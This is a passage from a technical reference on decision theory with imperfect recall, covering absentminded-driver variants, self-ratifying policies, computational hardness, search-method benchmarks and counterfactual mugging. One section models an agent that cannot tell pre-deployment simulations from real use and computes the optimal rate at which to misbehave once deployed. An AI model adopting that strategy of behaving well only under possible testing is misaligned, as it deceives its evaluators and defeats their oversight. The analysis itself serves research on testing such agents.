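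She loses information about the coin in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, even though under this policy she never learns how it landed. Their condition requires that if two decision points in one information set follow different moves of chance, the agent must have met the same information sets on the way to each. This fails at the red gate, because she has passed the green gate in one case and not in the other. Under other policies she would actually forget something. If she always stopped at green and went on at red, then at the red gate she would know that it came first, but at the green gate she would no longer know which came first.

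### A road with three self-ratifying policies

With absentmindedness, even a problem with a single information set can have several self-ratifying policies. The following example was invented for this reference.

A driver comes to an intersection where exiting pays 3. If he continues, a fair coin decides what happens next. On one side of the coin the trip ends with a payoff of 0. On the other he comes to a second intersection that looks just like the first, where exiting pays 0 and continuing pays 5. If he continues with probability p at any intersection, his ex ante expected utility is

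V(p) = 3(1 − p) + p × ½ × 5p = 3 − 3p + 2.5p².

The one-act test weights each decision point by its frequency. He reaches the first intersection once in every run and the second with probability p/2. Exiting scores 1 × 3 + p/2 × 0 = 3. Continuing is worth ½ × 5p = 2.5p at the first intersection and 5 at the second, so it scores 2.5p + p/2 × 5 = 5p.

| Probability of continuing | Score of exiting | Score of continuing | Ex ante expected utility | Does the policy pass? |
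|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.725 | No |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | No |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |

Three policies ratify themselves. Always exiting is the best policy, with an expected utility of 3. Always continuing has an expected utility of 2.5, and it ratifies itself because a driver who will continue at the second intersection has a good reason to continue at the first. Continuing with probability 0.6 is the worst policy, with an expected utility of 2.1, and it ratifies itself only because V has zero slope at its minimum.

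A policy can fail the test and still be better than some that pass. Continuing with probability 0.1, for example, is better than two of the three policies that pass, but it fails because a nearby policy is better still.

The policy of 0.6 is also unstable. If the driver became slightly more likely to continue, continuing would look better than exiting, and he would want to continue even more often. If he became slightly less likely to, he would move towards always exiting. The other two policies are stable, since small departures from them give him a reason to return. If he considers a new rule for the rest of the drive, as in the test of time consistency, 0.6 fails, but always continuing still passes.

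An evidential driver with halfer beliefs keeps only the best policy. By the companion theorem, he values each rule at V. If his policy is always to continue, he compares its value of 2.5 with the 3 he would get from always exiting, and he switches. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that this holds generally when an agent has only one information set. Changing her rule at that set changes her whole policy, so only policies that are best in advance pass the evidential test. With two or more sets, she can again keep a worse policy, as the matching-choices example shows.

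### When passing the test is enough

The original driver has one self-ratifying policy and the driver with the coin has three because their expected utilities have different shapes. The original driver's, V(p) = 4p − 3p², is an arch, while the other's, 3 − 3p + 2.5p², is a valley. The shapes differ because of the second intersection. The original driver does best to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, so he gains by acting differently at the two. The driver with the coin does best to continue at both, so the more often he continues at one, the more attractive continuing at the other becomes, and this reinforcement can make a habit self-ratifying.

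If V is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph, then any policy that passes the test is best. Suppose a better policy exists and the agent moves towards it in a straight line. V rises most steeply at the start, so a small first step would help, and by the proof by slopes, her present policy would fail the test. With several information sets, V has to be concave in all the probabilities together. In the problem of the matching choices, V is a straight line in either probability alone, but it falls and then rises if she moves both at once from two lefts to two rights.

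Perfect recall gives the same guarantee if the agent also chooses well at information sets she never reaches, and so do Conitzer's additive games, where no decision affects the payoff from another. Some problems with absentmindedness also have a special structure that helps. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) studies a negotiation in which a proposer repeatedly offers one of two deals before a deadline. The respondent can accept or reject but can't tell how many periods remain. Each prefers a different deal, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Wittbrodt defines equilibrium by the one-act test, but in equilibrium the respondent still behaves as if he had committed in advance to one probability of accepting and applied it throughout.

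A small case shows how this works. Suppose there are two periods and no cost of delay. The proposer's favourite deal gives her 4 and the respondent 1, and his favourite gives her 2 and him 3. In one equilibrium she insists on her favourite in the first period. In the second she insists with probability 2/3 and otherwise concedes. If he accepts her favourite with probability p whenever she offers it, his ex ante expected utility is

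p + (1 − p)[2/3 × p + 1/3 × 3] = 1 + 2/3 × p − 2/3 × p².

His expected payoff peaks at p = ½, where it equals 7/6. At that point he is also indifferent between accepting and rejecting under the one-act test. The negotiation fails with probability 1/6, because he sometimes rejects her last offer without realising that it is the last.

The guarantee depends partly on the proposer. Suppose there are three periods and she concedes, if at all, only in the last. Always accepting would then pass the respondent's one-act test, because if he rejected once, he would receive the same offer again and accept it. He could do better by rejecting often enough to sometimes reach the concession. But these two strategies do not form an equilibrium, because the proposer would never concede to a respondent who always accepts.

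The result also does not guarantee that the respondent ends up in the equilibrium he likes best. In another equilibrium, the proposer always insists on her favourite and he always accepts, for a payoff of 1. In a third, he would reject her favourite, so she always offers his, for a payoff of 3. If she unexpectedly insisted, he could believe that it was still the first period and wait for a better offer. His rule is a best response to her strategy in all three equilibria, but his payoff varies from 1 to 3. Wittbrodt finds that the third equilibrium has no counterpart when the respondent remembers, because he would then know when he was facing the final offer and would accept it.

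### The difficulty of finding the best policy

An agent could avoid bad self-ratifying policies by computing the best policy before she starts. For the driver this takes one line of calculus, but in large problems it may be impossible in practice.

A problem is NP-complete if it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most researchers believe that none exists. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that questions such as whether any policy reaches a certain expected utility are NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that the problem stays hard even when a rough answer is enough. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches the target or every policy falls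 short of it by a fixed margin, for any margin below 1/8.

In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues give a proof that shows how forgetting makes the best policy hard to find. They start from a logic puzzle in which the goal is to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that every statement on a list is true. Each statement has the form "this or that or the other" and mentions three variables. In the decision problem, chance picks a statement, and the agent assigns values to its three variables one at a time. She gets 1 if the statement comes out true and 0 otherwise. Each time, she sees only the name of the current variable and forgets what she has already been asked, so she has to treat a variable the same way whichever statement it comes from. She can be certain of getting 1 only if a single assignment makes every statement true, so anyone who could quickly find her best policy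 could quickly solve the puzzle.

In the same problem, a pure policy ratifies itself if no change to a single variable would make more of the statements true. Someone working on the puzzle can easily get stuck at such a policy, because improving on it may require changing several variables together, and there are too many combinations to try.

The agent can't avoid the difficulty by looking only at self-ratifying policies. A policy that is best in advance always ratifies itself, so if any policy reaches a target expected utility, some self-ratifying policy does too. Tewolde and colleagues therefore prove that finding out whether a self-ratifying policy reaches the target is also NP-hard.

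Finding some self-ratifying policy, good or bad, is easier. Since these policies are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of V, the agent can start anywhere and keep moving uphill until no direction increases V. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that this method is fast if a small error is acceptable, but its running time grows with the reciprocal of the error, so each extra decimal place multiplies the work. A method whose running time grew only with the number of decimal places would also solve a large class of other search problems that researchers believe to be hard. Some simple problems have self-ratifying policies only at irrational probabilities, so an exact answer can't always be written as a fraction.

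The evidential test excludes more bad policies, but the policies that pass it are harder to find. With one information set, only the best policies pass, so a fast general method for finding policies that approximately pass would also find approximately best policies. Tewolde and colleagues show that no such method exists under a standard assumption about computation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* finds an exception when the number of acts at each information set has a fixed limit.

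Algorithms can quickly find the best policy for problems with "A-loss recall", in which any information the agent loses can be traced to her forgetting her own acts. The problem with the two matching choices is an example, so a problem can be easy to solve in advance and still have bad policies that ratify themselves.

### What search methods find in practice

These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary problems could be much easier. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first set of test problems for comparing search methods on forgetful agents. It reports tests on 61 problems of three types, whose decision trees range from fewer than 100 nodes to more than 20 million.

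In the first type, a tester simulates an agent before deciding whether to deploy it, and the agent can't tell a simulation from the real thing. In the second, the agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but for privacy reasons must forget every unsuitable person it has checked. This is like a game of Battleship in which the player forgets her misses. The third type consists of random game trees with random payoffs between 0 and 1.

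Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the first type with an agent that gets 10 if it misbehaves after deployment and 1 if it behaves well. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5, up to twice, and the agent gets 0 if it misbehaves in one. If the tester decides afresh before each simulation, an agent that behaves well with probability g has an expected utility of

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

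The first factor is the probability that the agent passes every simulation, and the second is its expected payoff after deployment. The best policy is to behave well with probability about 0.55, which gives an expected utility of about 2.43. But always misbehaving, which has an expected utility of 2, also ratifies itself. An agent that behaved well just once might pass one simulation, but it would fail the next if there was one. However, a search that moves uphill would end at this worse policy only if it started with g below about 0.02, so it would rarely get stuck there.

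The researchers compared two main methods of increasing expected utility. Gradient descent, which here goes up despite its name, repeatedly takes a step in the direction where expected utility rises fastest, then adjusts the result so that the probabilities are still valid. Its performance depends on the size of the steps. For each act, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that act would have done than the current policy. It then chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals, so it needs no step size. A variant called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero. Regret matching had been very successful in two-player games such as poker, but researchers had rarely used it for problems like these.

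Tewolde and colleagues ran each method twelve times on each problem, starting from random policies, and report the median. A run ended when the policy came within one millionth of passing the test, or when the run reached a time or step limit. For comparison, they also used Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes, but it finished on only 28% of the problems.

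Regret matching was usually faster than plain gradient descent, and often much faster. On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and RM⁺ took 7. RM⁺ also matched the best value found by any method on 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent. AMSGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts its steps, came within the required margin on all but one problem, but the researchers tried 27 settings for it and reported the best.

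| Problem | Best value found by Gurobi | Gradient descent | AMSGrad | RM⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 13,000 nodes | 10.38 (proved best) | 10.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| Random, 24,000 nodes | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Random, 35,000 nodes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random, 42,000 nodes | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Simulation, 540,000 nodes | 6.41 | 8.54 | 8.54 | 8.54 |
| Candidate search, 10 million nodes | none | 24.64 | 24.47 | 24.76 |

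In the main comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, Gurobi finished on six problems, none of them random, and all the uphill methods found the best policy on each. In the full results, Gurobi also finished on a random problem with about 12,000 nodes. It found a policy worth 1.00 there, while the median runs of the other methods reached between 0.90 and 0.97.

Rand-24k, the problem with 24,000 nodes, shows that a policy can ratify itself without being optimal. Gurobi ran out of time, but by then it had found a policy worth 0.72. The uphill methods all met the required margin and stopped at median values of 0.66 to 0.68, so they had found policies that ratify themselves almost exactly but are worth at least 5% less than Gurobi's. At least half of each method's runs did no better than its median, though the best of the twelve runs may have come closer to 0.72.

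An agent can reduce this risk by searching from several starting points and keeping the best result. For the driver with the coin, an uphill search from a random p ends at the worse stable policy with probability 0.4. If the agent runs twelve such searches, all of them will end there only about once in 60,000 attempts. Restarting works here because a large share of starting points lead to the best policy, which is not true of every problem.

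In their appendix, Tewolde and colleagues construct problems in which nearly every start leads to a very bad policy. One member of the family has an expected utility of

100x²⁰⁰ − 2x¹⁰⁰ + 0.01,

where x is the probability of a certain act. The agent wins a large prize only if she takes the act 200 times in a row, and she risks a small loss if she takes it 100 times. Always taking it is worth 98.01 and never taking it is worth 0.01. But expected utility falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.955, so an uphill search that starts anywhere in that range heads for 0. By changing the numbers, the researchers can make the result as bad as they like and the chance of avoiding it as small as they like.

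Regret matching and gradient descent can also fail on different problems. Suppose an agent's expected utility is 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest at x = ½ and zero at both ends. Regret matching's first step is so large that it overshoots the maximum and lands at 0 or 1. The slope is zero there, so it stays at the worst policy. Gradient descent with small steps finds the maximum if it starts near enough. In another example from the same paper, gradient descent gets stuck at a low local maximum in the middle, while regret matching steps past it to a higher value at the edge.

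Good performance on the test problems therefore doesn't show that bad self-ratifying policies are rare in general. Tewolde and colleagues were surprised by how well the uphill methods did, and they leave open why regret matching so often reaches higher values.

### What learning agents settle on

An agent may also arrive at a policy by trial and error, without writing down the decision tree. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as on the act it chooses. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know it always gives way.

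Their main theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that every act the policy uses has the highest expected reward under that policy. The learner must eventually choose only acts it estimates to be best, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. The theorem holds because, if the policy settled on an act that was worse than another, accurate estimates would lead the learner to stop choosing that act.

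Bell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a learner that plays a coordination game against an opponent who uses the same policy. If both choose *a*, each gets 2; if both choose *b*, each gets 1; otherwise they get nothing. The learner has three ratifiable policies: always *a*, always *b*, and *a* with probability 1/3. The forgetful agent whose two choices must match has the same three, and the opponent's choice here takes the place of her other choice.

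The theorem also suggests how a learner would fare in place of the driver with the coin. Suppose it records its final payoff after every visit to an intersection. Its averages then weight each intersection by how often it visits, as thirder beliefs do. If it usually exits, it will gain little from occasionally continuing, because it will probably exit at the second intersection. If it usually continues, an occasional exit will look like a mistake. Its early habits can therefore decide whether it ends up with 3 or 2.5, and trying the other action at one intersection at a time won't correct a bad habit.

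In some problems the best policy is not ratifiable, so a learner of this kind can't converge to it. Bell and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which a learner that takes one box with probability π expects 10π from taking one box and 10π + 5 from taking both. Taking both always looks better by 5, so it is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that settles on it gets 5, although it would get 10 from always taking one box.

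This is consistent with the theorem that a policy that is best in advance always ratifies itself. In that theorem, the choice of a predictor's copy counts as one of the agent's own acts, but this learner only compares rewards from the boxes in front of it. It never tries a different act inside the predictor's simulation, so its estimates leave out the main benefit of taking one box.

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, the learner may not converge to it. Bell and colleagues prove that one always exists if rewards and later events depend continuously on the policy. In one of their examples, a man must choose between two cities while Death, who can predict his policy, waits in the city the man is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability ½. A learner that chooses the act with the highest estimated value, except in rare experiments, never gives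 the two cities equal probability, so it can't converge. They also construct a problem with three acts in which a learner that mixes more smoothly is driven away from the only ratifiable policy. Small departures from the driver's policy of 0.6 also tend to grow, so a learner is unlikely to settle there even though the theorem does not exclude it.

These results assume that the learner keeps trying every act. If it experiments too little, Bell and colleagues can show only that the acts it keeps using all have the same expected reward. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition. The original absent-minded driver might therefore keep exiting at the first intersection for a payoff of 0, even though that policy is not self-ratifying, because he never finds out what happens if he continues.

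## Policies that look better once the agent is in the situation

An agent who follows a worse self-ratifying policy may have no reason to regret it. A policy's conditional expected utility is its value to an agent who follows it, judged at an information set using beliefs consistent with the policy. The reader who commented on Taylor's post pointed out that this value can be higher for a self-ratifying policy that is worse in advance. The commenter thought this apparent paradox was essentially a disagreement about counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent is asked to pay for a benefit it would have received only if a coin had landed the other way.

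### Two policies on the same road

Take, for example, the road whose second intersection depends on a coin flip. In advance, always exiting is worth 3 and always continuing is worth 2.5. Both policies are self-ratifying.

A driver who always exits knows that any intersection he comes to is the first, so he still expects 3 when he gets there. A driver who always continues reaches the first intersection on every drive and the second on half of them. As a thirder, he gives them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Continuing is worth 2.5 at the first and 5 at the second, so he expects

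2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 5 = 10/3.

Exiting now would be worth only 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2. He is content with his policy, and he expects to earn more than a driver who always exits, but on average he will earn less.

The extra value comes from counting each lucky trip twice. Suppose that each driver makes a hundred trips and that an observer at every intersection records the trip's final payoff. For the driver who always exits, the observers make a hundred records of 3. For the driver who always continues, they make about 150 records. The fifty unlucky trips produce 50 records of 0, and the fifty lucky trips produce 100 records of 5 because each passes two intersections. The average record is 500/150 = 10/3, while the average payoff per trip is 2.5.

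In general, let N be the number of visits to the information set in one run and U the payoff of that run. The thirder's conditional expected utility is

E[N × U] / E[N] = E[U] + Cov(N, U) / E[N],

where E is the average over runs and Cov, the covariance, is positive if runs with more visits tend to pay more. When the driver always continues, the covariance is 5 − 1.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. Dividing it by the 1.5 expected visits gives 5/6, which raises his valuation from 2.5 to 10/3. When he always exits, N is always 1 and his valuation stays at 3.

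The figures 3 and 10/3 rest on different beliefs, so neither driver has to choose between them. If each driver uses his current beliefs to compare the two rules for the rest of the trip, he prefers his own rule.

| Policy the driver has followed | Always exiting from now on | Always continuing from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 3 | 2.5 |
| Always continue | 2 | 10/3 |

The driver who always exits has no reason to prefer the other driver's policy. If he switched to continuing now, he would be starting from the first intersection, before the coin is tossed.

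An evidential thirder does compare 3 with 10/3, because he treats his choice as evidence about whether he has already got past the coin. He therefore always continues, and over a hundred trips he earns about 50 less than he could. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues against rejecting thirder beliefs because of losses like this, since those beliefs are justified independently of how well they work with EDT. The notes support the essay. Of the 150 notes, 100 come from a first intersection, so the driver is right to assign probability 2/3 to being at one. His only mistake is to choose a policy by its average per note instead of its average per trip.

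### What halfer beliefs change

A halfer who always continues assigns probability 1/2 each to the unlucky and lucky trips, then splits the lucky trip's probability equally between its two intersections. Both intersections lead to 5, so he expects 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 5 = 2.5. He expects 3 if he always exits, so always continuing, the worse policy, no longer looks better.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. The halfer gets a total of 2.5, and so escapes the reversal, only if he believes that, if this is the first intersection, the fair coin will land in his favour with probability 1/3, although nobody has tossed it yet. If he used 1/2 instead, he would value the first intersection at 2.5. Since he thinks he is there with probability 3/4, his total would then be 3/4 × 2.5 + 1/4 × 5 = 3.125, and always continuing would look better again. Schwarz found the same oddity in the halfer who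 tosses his own coin.

The companion result for evidential agents shows that the escape works for any two policies that differ only in what the agent does at one information set, since that difference can't change her chance of reaching it. This is always true of two policies for a driver with only one information set, but it may not be for an agent with several, because her policies can also differ in what she does elsewhere, which could change that chance.

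### The price of a trip

The original absent-minded driver has only one self-ratifying policy, but he too values the trip more once he is at an intersection. *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) examines this rise, which Piccione and Rubinstein report as the "expectation paradox". In the bar, the driver is indifferent between the trip and a sure payoff of 4/3. At an intersection, he values the trip at 8/5 and would refuse 4/3, although he was certain all along that he would reach one.

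Grove and Halpern reply that the expected value of a game with absentmindedness is not well defined in the middle of play. Piccione and Rubinstein describe Grove and Halpern's analysis as comparing two ways of assigning probabilities to the driver's possible positions. One amounts to halfer beliefs and gives the trip an expected value of 4/3, and the other amounts to thirder beliefs and gives 8/5.

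Of these numbers, 4/3 is the average payoff per trip and 8/5 is the average payoff per intersection. The driver can choose badly if he uses the wrong one. Suppose that at every intersection a stranger offers him 1.5 in exchange for his payoff from the rest of the trip. If his policy is to refuse and to continue with probability 2/3, he compares 1.5 with 8/5 and refuses. He then averages 4/3 per trip, when accepting at the first intersection would have given him 1.5 on every trip.

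Refusing is therefore self-ratifying, but so is always accepting. A driver who always accepts knows he is at the first intersection. If he turns down the stranger once, the best he can do is continue and take 1.5 at the next intersection, so he gains nothing. The offer creates a second self-ratifying policy, which is better by 1/6 in advance but looks worse by 1/10 at an intersection.

### The forgetful passenger

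In the driver's case, it is hard to separate what he should believe from what he should do. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) separates the two with the example of a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, and the passenger can neither tell the intersections apart nor remember whether he has passed one. At the start, he assigns probability 1/4 to reaching the end of the road. At an intersection, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second, so his probability of reaching the end becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

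Someone offers him a $30 lottery ticket at the start and again at each intersection. It pays $100 if the car reaches the end. The ticket has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an intersection. He should therefore refuse it at the start and buy it later, even though he knows at the start that he will reach an intersection and want to buy it there.

Aumann and colleagues explain this by counting the tickets he buys. He would get one at the start, but if he buys at intersections, he gets one at each intersection the car passes.

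- With probability 1/2, the car leaves at the first intersection and he loses $30.
- With probability 1/4, it leaves at the second and he loses $60.
- With probability 1/4, it reaches the end and he wins $200 on tickets that cost him $60.

On average he gains $5 per trip. Ideally he would buy only at the second intersection, where the ticket is a bargain, because at the first it is as bad as at the start. Since he can't tell the intersections apart, the best he can do is buy at both, which is also what he would plan to do at the start.

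The passenger's gain per trip is his gain per intersection multiplied by 1.5, the expected number of intersections. His thirder valuation gives the right advice because he buys and collects on a separate ticket at each visit. The driver receives his payoff only once, however often he considers it. For the driver with the coin, 10/3 would be the fair price of a ticket sold at every intersection that paid the same amount as the trip, but it is not a reason to prefer always continuing.

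Aumann and colleagues add an example in which the passenger never meets the same information set twice. His probability of reaching a particular outcome is 1/3 at the start and is sure to become 1/2 later, so a $100 prize for that outcome is worth $33.33 to him at first and $50 afterwards. We can produce these numbers with three equally likely routes, one past a red sign, one past a green sign and one past both. If the passenger forgets each sign after passing it, at either sign he assigns probability 1/2 to being on the route with both. Halfer and thirder beliefs agree here because no history visits an information set twice. The halfer rule divides a history's probability only among its visits to the same information set, so the agent still counts the route with both signs once at each sign.

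### A worse policy that looks better everywhere

The same overlap can reverse the ranking of two policies, even for a halfer. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent either to a red room or straight to a green one. In the red room, she can stop for a payoff of 6 or go on to the green room, where she won't remember whether she came through the red one. In the green room, she must choose left or right. If she came straight there, left yields 2 and right yields 0. If she came through the red room, left yields 0 and right yields 7.

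| Policy | Ex ante expected utility | Value in the red room | Value in the green room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in red, go left in green | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Go on in red, go right in green | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |

The best policy in advance is to stop in the red room and go left in the green room, but the policy of going on from the red room and going right in the green room has a higher value in both rooms. Both policies are self-ratifying. In the red room, stopping gets the agent 6, while going on gets her 0 if she would go left in the green room and 7 if she would go right. In the green room, she believes under the first policy that she came straight there, so left is better. Under the second policy, she thinks it equally likely that she came through the red room, so right is worth 3.5 and left is worth 1.

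A policy can be better in every room and worse overall, even though she is certain to visit at least one room. Under the policy that is worse overall, the run with payoff 7 passes through both rooms and raises the value of each, while the run with payoff 0 passes through only the green one. Under the policy that is better overall, she sees the green room only when the coin has sent her straight there, so being in it is evidence of a lower payoff.

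This also shows why the agent can't fix the comparison by changing her beliefs. In each room, she already has the probabilities that ordinary conditioning would give her, and thirders and halfers agree on them. To rank the two policies correctly, she has to account for how often each policy brings her to each room, which she can do only by evaluating them from the start of the tree.

### Ten people and one donation

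Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem, named after its inventor's online pseudonym, produces a similar reversal without any forgetting. Ten people want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They sit in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, he picks one of them at random to be a decider, and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many deciders there are.

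Each decider answers yes or no. If they all answer no, the charity gets $700 however the coin landed. If they all answer yes, it gets $1,000 on tails, when there are nine of them, and $100 on heads, when there is one. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

Before the toss, a group that plans to answer "yes" expects to raise 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $100 = $550. Planning to answer "no" raises $700, so "no" is the better plan. But someone who learns that she is a decider raises her probability for tails to 0.9, because nine people out of ten are deciders after tails and only one in ten after heads. "Yes" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, while "no" is still worth $700.

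Everyone answering no is an equilibrium, and so is everyone answering yes. If everyone else would answer no, a decider who answers yes causes a disagreement on tails and raises $100 on heads, for an expected $10 instead of $700. If everyone else would answer yes, a decider who answers no raises nothing on tails and $700 on heads, for an expected $70 instead of $910. In a third, much worse equilibrium, each decider answers yes with probability about 0.71. The deciders then disagree so often that the plan's expected value in advance is only about $160.

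The $910 assumes that every decider answers yes, so a single decider can't get it by changing only her own answer. This removes the conflict for someone who takes the others' answers as given, because she has a reason to stay with whichever equilibrium the group has chosen. The conflict remains for someone who thinks the others reason exactly as she does and will give the same answer, since she is choosing between $910 and $700. Unlike the driver with the coin, she can't be accused of scoring the two policies with different beliefs, because her probability for the coin is the same whichever answer the group gives.

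She leaves out the case in which she is not a decider, which was just as likely before the toss. In that case the coin probably landed heads, and a policy of answering yes is worth only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. The policy of answering yes is therefore worth $210 more than answering no if she is a decider, but $510 less if she is not. Since each case has probability 1/2, no is better by $150 on average, which is the difference between the two plans before the toss.

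Whether halfer beliefs help depends on whether the agent is the group or each member. If we treat the group as one agent, its information set is reached once on heads and nine times on tails. Every run reaches it at least once, so a halfer keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and values the answers at $550 and $700. But each member is a separate person who might not have been a decider, so even a halfer should update the probability of tails to 0.9.

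The dispute disappears if the organiser acts on the answer of just one decider, chosen at random. A given decider's answer then counts with probability 1/9 after tails and with certainty after heads. Given that her answer counts, the odds for tails drop from nine to one to even. Yes is then worth $550 and no is worth $700, so only no is self-ratifying. Choosing one of the nine answers has the same effect on the odds as the halfer's division of a history among its visits, but here the effect follows from ordinary conditional probability.

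### Counterfactual mugging

In the original problem, a decider who updates on her role stops giving weight to the case where she would have been a bystander. Counterfactual mugging isolates this feature. In Nesov's version (*Counterfactual Mugging*, 2009), a perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails.

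Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. Nesov stipulates that she hears of the arrangement only after the coin has landed, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand.

People who would pay argue that the agent should want to be the kind of person who pays, and that being such a person means handing over the money when asked. People who would refuse answer that the toss is over and Omega will not come back. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* raises a different objection by imagining a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent would meet No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise, paying would be the better policy only if r were below about 0.33. A standard reply is that No-mega is irrelevant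 because she has met Omega. But someone who judges policies in advance can't rely on that reply, because she has to use the probabilities she had before she met either. The driver's story includes a planning stage in the bar, but we have to construct one for her.

In counterfactual mugging, as in the puzzle about self-ratifying policies, the policy that is worse in advance looks better to the agent when she has to act. But counterfactual mugging has only one self-ratifying policy, not two. If nobody runs a copy of the agent, her payment can't affect the prediction, so a causal agent can ratify only refusing. Suppose instead that if the coin lands heads, Omega runs a copy of her, tells it that the coin landed tails, and asks it for the money. When asked, she then gives equal probability to being the copy and being the real agent. Paying is worth $4,950 to her, just as it was in advance, so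 the reversal disappears and paying is the only self-ratifying policy.

A modified version does reproduce the puzzle. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails, and after heads pays only $100, provided that two copies, run separately, both agree to pay. In advance, paying has an expected loss of 50 cents. When Omega asks for the money, a thirder gives probability 2/3 to being a copy, so paying seems worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. Both policies ratify themselves, since a copy that departs from either one alone gains nothing. The agent who judges from inside the situation pays and the one who plans in advance refuses, the opposite of what happens in Nesov's version.

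In both cases, a thirder's valuation weights each run by how often it visits the information set, as the formula with N and U shows. If there are no copies of the mugged agent, its information set comes up once after tails and never after heads, so heads gets no weight. On the road with the coin, every run reaches an intersection, so the driver counts them all but gives the lucky ones double weight. The commenter's claim is therefore true of the formula, but the weights change for different reasons in the two cases, and agents who agree about one can disagree about the other.

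| How the agent compares policies | Road with the coin | Mugging without copies |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | Exit | Pay |
| From inside, as a halfer | Exit | Refuse |
| From inside, as a thirder | Continue | Refuse |

The halfer stops caring what would have happened after heads, but on the road it still chooses the policy that is best in advance. The two agents who refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging disagree about the road, so that disagreement isn't really about counterfactual mugging.

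The claim is more plausible if we replace the driver with two agents, as Gilboa does, each equally likely to act at the first intersection. If both always continue, each agent gets a turn with probability 3/4. An agent misses her turn only when the other agent went first and the coin toss was unlucky, in which case the driver gets 0. If she does get a turn, the expected payoff is 10/3. If both always exit, the driver gets 3 whether or not she has a turn. An agent who compares 10/3 with 3 therefore ignores the runs in which she has no turn, much as the mugged agent ignores heads. But this comparison has the same limit as Gilboa's original game, since a single driver gets a turn on every trip.

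## Whether agents that follow self-ratifying policies can be led into a sure loss

An agent who values the same prospects differently at different times may be open to exploitation. Philosophers study this danger with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one, although together they are certain to lose her money. A Dutch book is diachronic if the bookmaker offers the bets at different times.

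The test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent, since anyone can lose to a bookmaker who has already seen the coin. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the bets*, illustrates this with a trick against a thirder in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on heads. On Monday, when she gives tails probability 2/3, he sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails. She pays 35 and gets back 30 however the coin lands. But the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday, because if he also sold her the second bet on Tuesday, she would gain 5 if the coin landed tails. If Beauty knew he made this offer only on Mondays, she would learn the day from the offer, lower her probability for tails to 1/2, and refuse.

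A fair bookmaker must therefore offer a forgetful agent the same bet at every decision point in an information set. He may sell it to her several times in one run. Whether she should buy it depends on how her beliefs and decision theory account for the repetition.

### One bet sold twice

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a repeated bet that an agent with halfer beliefs accepts. A fair coin determines whether she visits an information set once or twice. At each visit, she can accept a bet that wins 1.1 if there is one visit and loses 1 if there are two. She gives each case probability 1/2 and values the bet at 1/2 × 1.1 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.05, so she accepts. If there are two visits, however, she loses 2 in total, so accepting has an ex ante expected utility of 1/2 × 1.1 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.45. A thirder values each bet at 1/3 × 1.1 − 2/3 × 1 = −0.3 and refuses.

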